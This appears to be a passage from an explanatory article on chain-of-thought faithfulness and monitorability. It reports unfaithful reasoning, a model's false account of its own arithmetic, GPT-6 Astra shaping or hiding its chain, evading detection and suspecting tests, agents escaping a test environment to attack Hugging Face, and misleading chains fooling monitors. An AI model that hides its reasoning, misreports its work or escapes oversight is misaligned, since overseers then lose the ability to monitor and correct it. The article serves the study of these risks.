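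Young tested 12 models whose weights are public and found 10,276 cases in which a hint seemed to have changed the answer. Acknowledgement ranged from 39.7 per cent for one model to 89.9 per cent for another, and a model's size hardly predicted its rate. The type of hint mattered too:

| Hint | Chains that acknowledge it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| An expert favours this answer | 53.9% |
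| Data attached to the question list this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

These rates depend heavily on the details of the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent here, almost double its earlier result. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a changed model and a broader definition of acknowledgement explain the difference. Two automated ways of judging the same chains gave overall rates of 69.7 and 82.6 per cent, and rates of 68.3 and 98.9 per cent for one model, Qwen3.5-27B. The experiments show that chains often leave out an influence, but they don't establish how often.

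A chain of thought that doesn't mention a hint may still be partly faithful. Exame reports that Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava found hints could shape a model's written steps even when the model didn't cite them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. Some changes of answer may also be accidental, because adding any sentence to a question can change a model's answer.

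*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful chains on ordinary benchmarks, without planted hints. For example, a model gave the same answer to two contradictory questions and wrote a different argument for each. Researchers can also damage a step of the chain and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study in which steps stopped having any effect on the answer after 70 to 85 per cent of the chain, though the remaining steps may still read like reasoning.

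### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for unstated steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They had it complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Because the model produces one token at a time, it might have written most of the line before choosing a rhyme.

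The researchers found signals for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When they suppressed the signal for "rabbit", the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the earlier words to fit. They also inserted a signal for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the new line ended with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. The model had therefore chosen the last word in advance and written the line to lead to it, but the text did not reveal this.

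They found such signals in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method, which replaces parts of the network with a more readable approximation, gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) tested the finding with a simpler method on 23 public models. The researchers averaged a model's activations at the end of lines that rhyme with one sound, and separately for lines that rhyme with another. They then added a multiple of the difference between the two averages at the end of a new first line. One model originally followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" after the change. The researchers found this kind of planning in models with as few as a billion parameters, which is small for a language model.

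A poem doesn't claim to report how the model wrote it, so a hidden rhyme doesn't make it unfaithful. In another example from Lindsey and colleagues, the model gave a false report of how it had added two numbers. It answered 95 when asked for 36 + 59. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Internally, one pathway had estimated that the sum was near 92, while another had used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ended in 5. The model had learned to explain addition from its training text, and its way of adding had developed separately.

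The model wrote this explanation after answering, so it could not have influenced the sum. A chain of thought written before the answer can influence it, because the network takes the chain as input while producing the rest of the text.

### The case for reading the chain anyway

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that an incomplete record can still help someone looking for misbehaviour. *Monitorability* is the extent to which a monitor, usually another AI model, can detect properties of a model's behaviour. It differs from faithfulness, since a chain of thought that leaves out half of the reasoning but includes "Let's hack" is unfaithful but easy to monitor.

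Their main argument is that a transformer can carry out a long enough series of dependent steps only by passing it through the text. While the network computes a token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes it down and reads it again. The text therefore serves as the model's working memory. By default people can understand that text, because the model learned to write from human language. On easier tasks, a model doesn't need to write its reasoning down but may still tend to do so.

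The argument is strongest for severe harms that take a lot of planning. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that some harmful actions need little reasoning, and that a model could write only the harmless part of its reasoning or use words in a way that people can't decode.

"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" describes the ability to monitor a model by reading its reasoning as fragile. Training that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep a model's chain of thought readable. Rewarding the model for a chain of thought that looks good may be worse, because the model could learn to write acceptable text without changing what it does. New designs could let models do more of their reasoning without words.

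*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) reports on the investigation after OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened.

### GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. The result is reassuring because a model that can't shape its chain of thought on request probably can't disguise its reasoning there either.

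Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported the opposite trend. The company asked models to solve problems while following an instruction about the chain, such as avoiding certain words. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9 per cent, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. When OpenAI asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about something other than the question, its chain described sunlight on a wooden desk, and it answered correctly.

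Astra was also harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol when nobody had asked it to change its chain, mostly because it wrote shorter chains and more often wrote none. The difference mostly disappeared when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, but not in every test. In one set of health questions, a planted change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, while its chains gave reasons that appeared unrelated to the change, much as in the hint experiments. When told to avoid detection, Astra sometimes succeeded, though OpenAI found no evidence that it could hide the reasoning a hard task requires inside unrelated text.

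The cause isn't clear. OpenAI hides the chain of thought from the automated graders that score a model's work in training, so that the model gains nothing directly by making its reasoning look good. The company is fairly confident that Astra's training involved no significant direct pressure of this kind. Indirect pressure is harder to rule out, because the same weights produce both the chain and the answer that the graders reward.

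OpenAI found that the increase in control came with a greater ability to work without a chain of thought. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of the tasks Astra can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. This weakens Korbak and colleagues' argument, since fewer tasks now require the model to write down its reasoning.

Astra's design could weaken it further. Kahn reports that part of the network is *looped*, meaning it processes a token several times before the model writes anything. Looping gives results another route back to earlier layers without leaving any text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and his colleagues responded that they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible, and the system card attributes little of the change in control to the architecture. Several critics worried more about other companies taking the technique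 further than about Astra.

OpenAI released the model partly because, in the company's tests, Astra respected safety restrictions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research tested a near-final version and considered the low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere, because at one setting Astra mentioned in its chain of thought that it might be undergoing a test in 41.1 per cent of samples. The model's actions alone would not have revealed this suspicion.

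Later findings also suggest that models are becoming harder to monitor. In November, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models that predict text better also reason better without a chain of thought, as do models with certain changes in architecture. They also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its chain. They call both measures, reasoning without a chain and control over it, imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent. On 2 December, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concluded from the institute's own tests that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

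### More text than a person can read

Even a faithful chain takes time to read. In Young's study, the median chain length for a multiple-choice question ranged from 827 tokens for one model to 3,818 for another. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so at 250 words a minute the longer chain takes between 11 and 12 minutes to read. If a system answered one question by a vote over 64 chains of that length, reading them all would take about 12 hours.

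People therefore leave most of the reading to other models, which is cheap. Young paid $48.99 to have Claude Sonnet 4 judge all 10,276 cases. A separate panel of three models handled the unclear cases. It received at most the first 4,000 characters of each chain of thought, or roughly 1,000 tokens, so it could have missed a hint mentioned later.

OpenAI uses several layers of automated monitoring, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Probes monitor the model's activations, reviewer models read its reasoning and tool use, and other models can investigate the full transcript before alerting a person. When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and over 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

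The length of a chain affects these monitors differently from human readers. In OpenAI's tests, monitors generally did better as chains got longer, because longer chains contained more evidence. Monitors that could read the chain also did much better on average than those that saw only the model's actions.

But a misleading chain of thought can also lead a monitor to the wrong conclusion. Exame describes a simulation by the AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19 per cent of them when it saw only the record of actions, and 51 per cent when it also received the full chain. OpenAI's published account gives neither a reason for the increase nor the number of cases, so the result may not hold elsewhere. The institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. Human readers have a similar weakness. In the SameGame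 study, people gave good ratings to a deliberately flawed explanation.

Many users of commercial models see only a summary of the chain, written by another model. A summary is quicker to read, but it can't restore what the chain left out, and it may leave out more. Little seems to be known about how often that happens. The closest measurement in Young's study compares the chain with the final answer. A rough keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of chains but only 28.6 per cent of answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

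Outside inspectors can't always get the full text of a model's reasoning. Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chains of thought, so it had to compare Astra with an older model. OpenAI also temporarily asked the AI Security Institute to use only OpenAI's models to process Astra's full chains. The institute said this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.
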